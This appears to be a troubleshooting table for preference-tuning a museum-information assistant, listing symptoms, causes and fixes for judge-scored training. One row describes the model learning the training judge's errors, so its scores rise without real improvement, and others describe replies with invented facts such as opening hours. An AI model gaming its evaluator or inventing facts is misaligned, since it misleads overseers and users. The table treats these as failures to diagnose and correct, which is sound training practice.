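| It says an answer is missing when the sheet has it | Too few pairs reject a false "not on the sheet" | Add such pairs, and check the fifth criterion |
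| The training judge's scores rise but the second judge's don't | It learned the training judge's errors | Audit the judge and relabel the pairs |
| Format rules pass but replies contain invented facts | Wrong labels on facts, or too little weight on them | Have the judge quote the sheet, and bar invented facts from chosen replies |
| Average scores rise but serious violations don't fall | The pairs rarely cover those violations | Collect questions that provoke them |
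| It ranks held-out pairs correctly but writes much as before | The rejected replies are unlike its own mistakes | Sample rejected replies from the model |
| It copies the museum's style but still invents hours | λ is too low, or the chosen replies include inventions | Check the chosen replies, then raise λ |
| Replies become much longer or shorter | The chosen replies have the wrong length, or the judge favours one | Match lengths within pairs |
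| French or arithmetic gets worse | The data is too narrow, or the learning rate too high | Add varied examples, and lower the learning rate |
| The win rate is high but violations are common | The comparison replies are too weak | Use a stronger opponent, and report violation rates |
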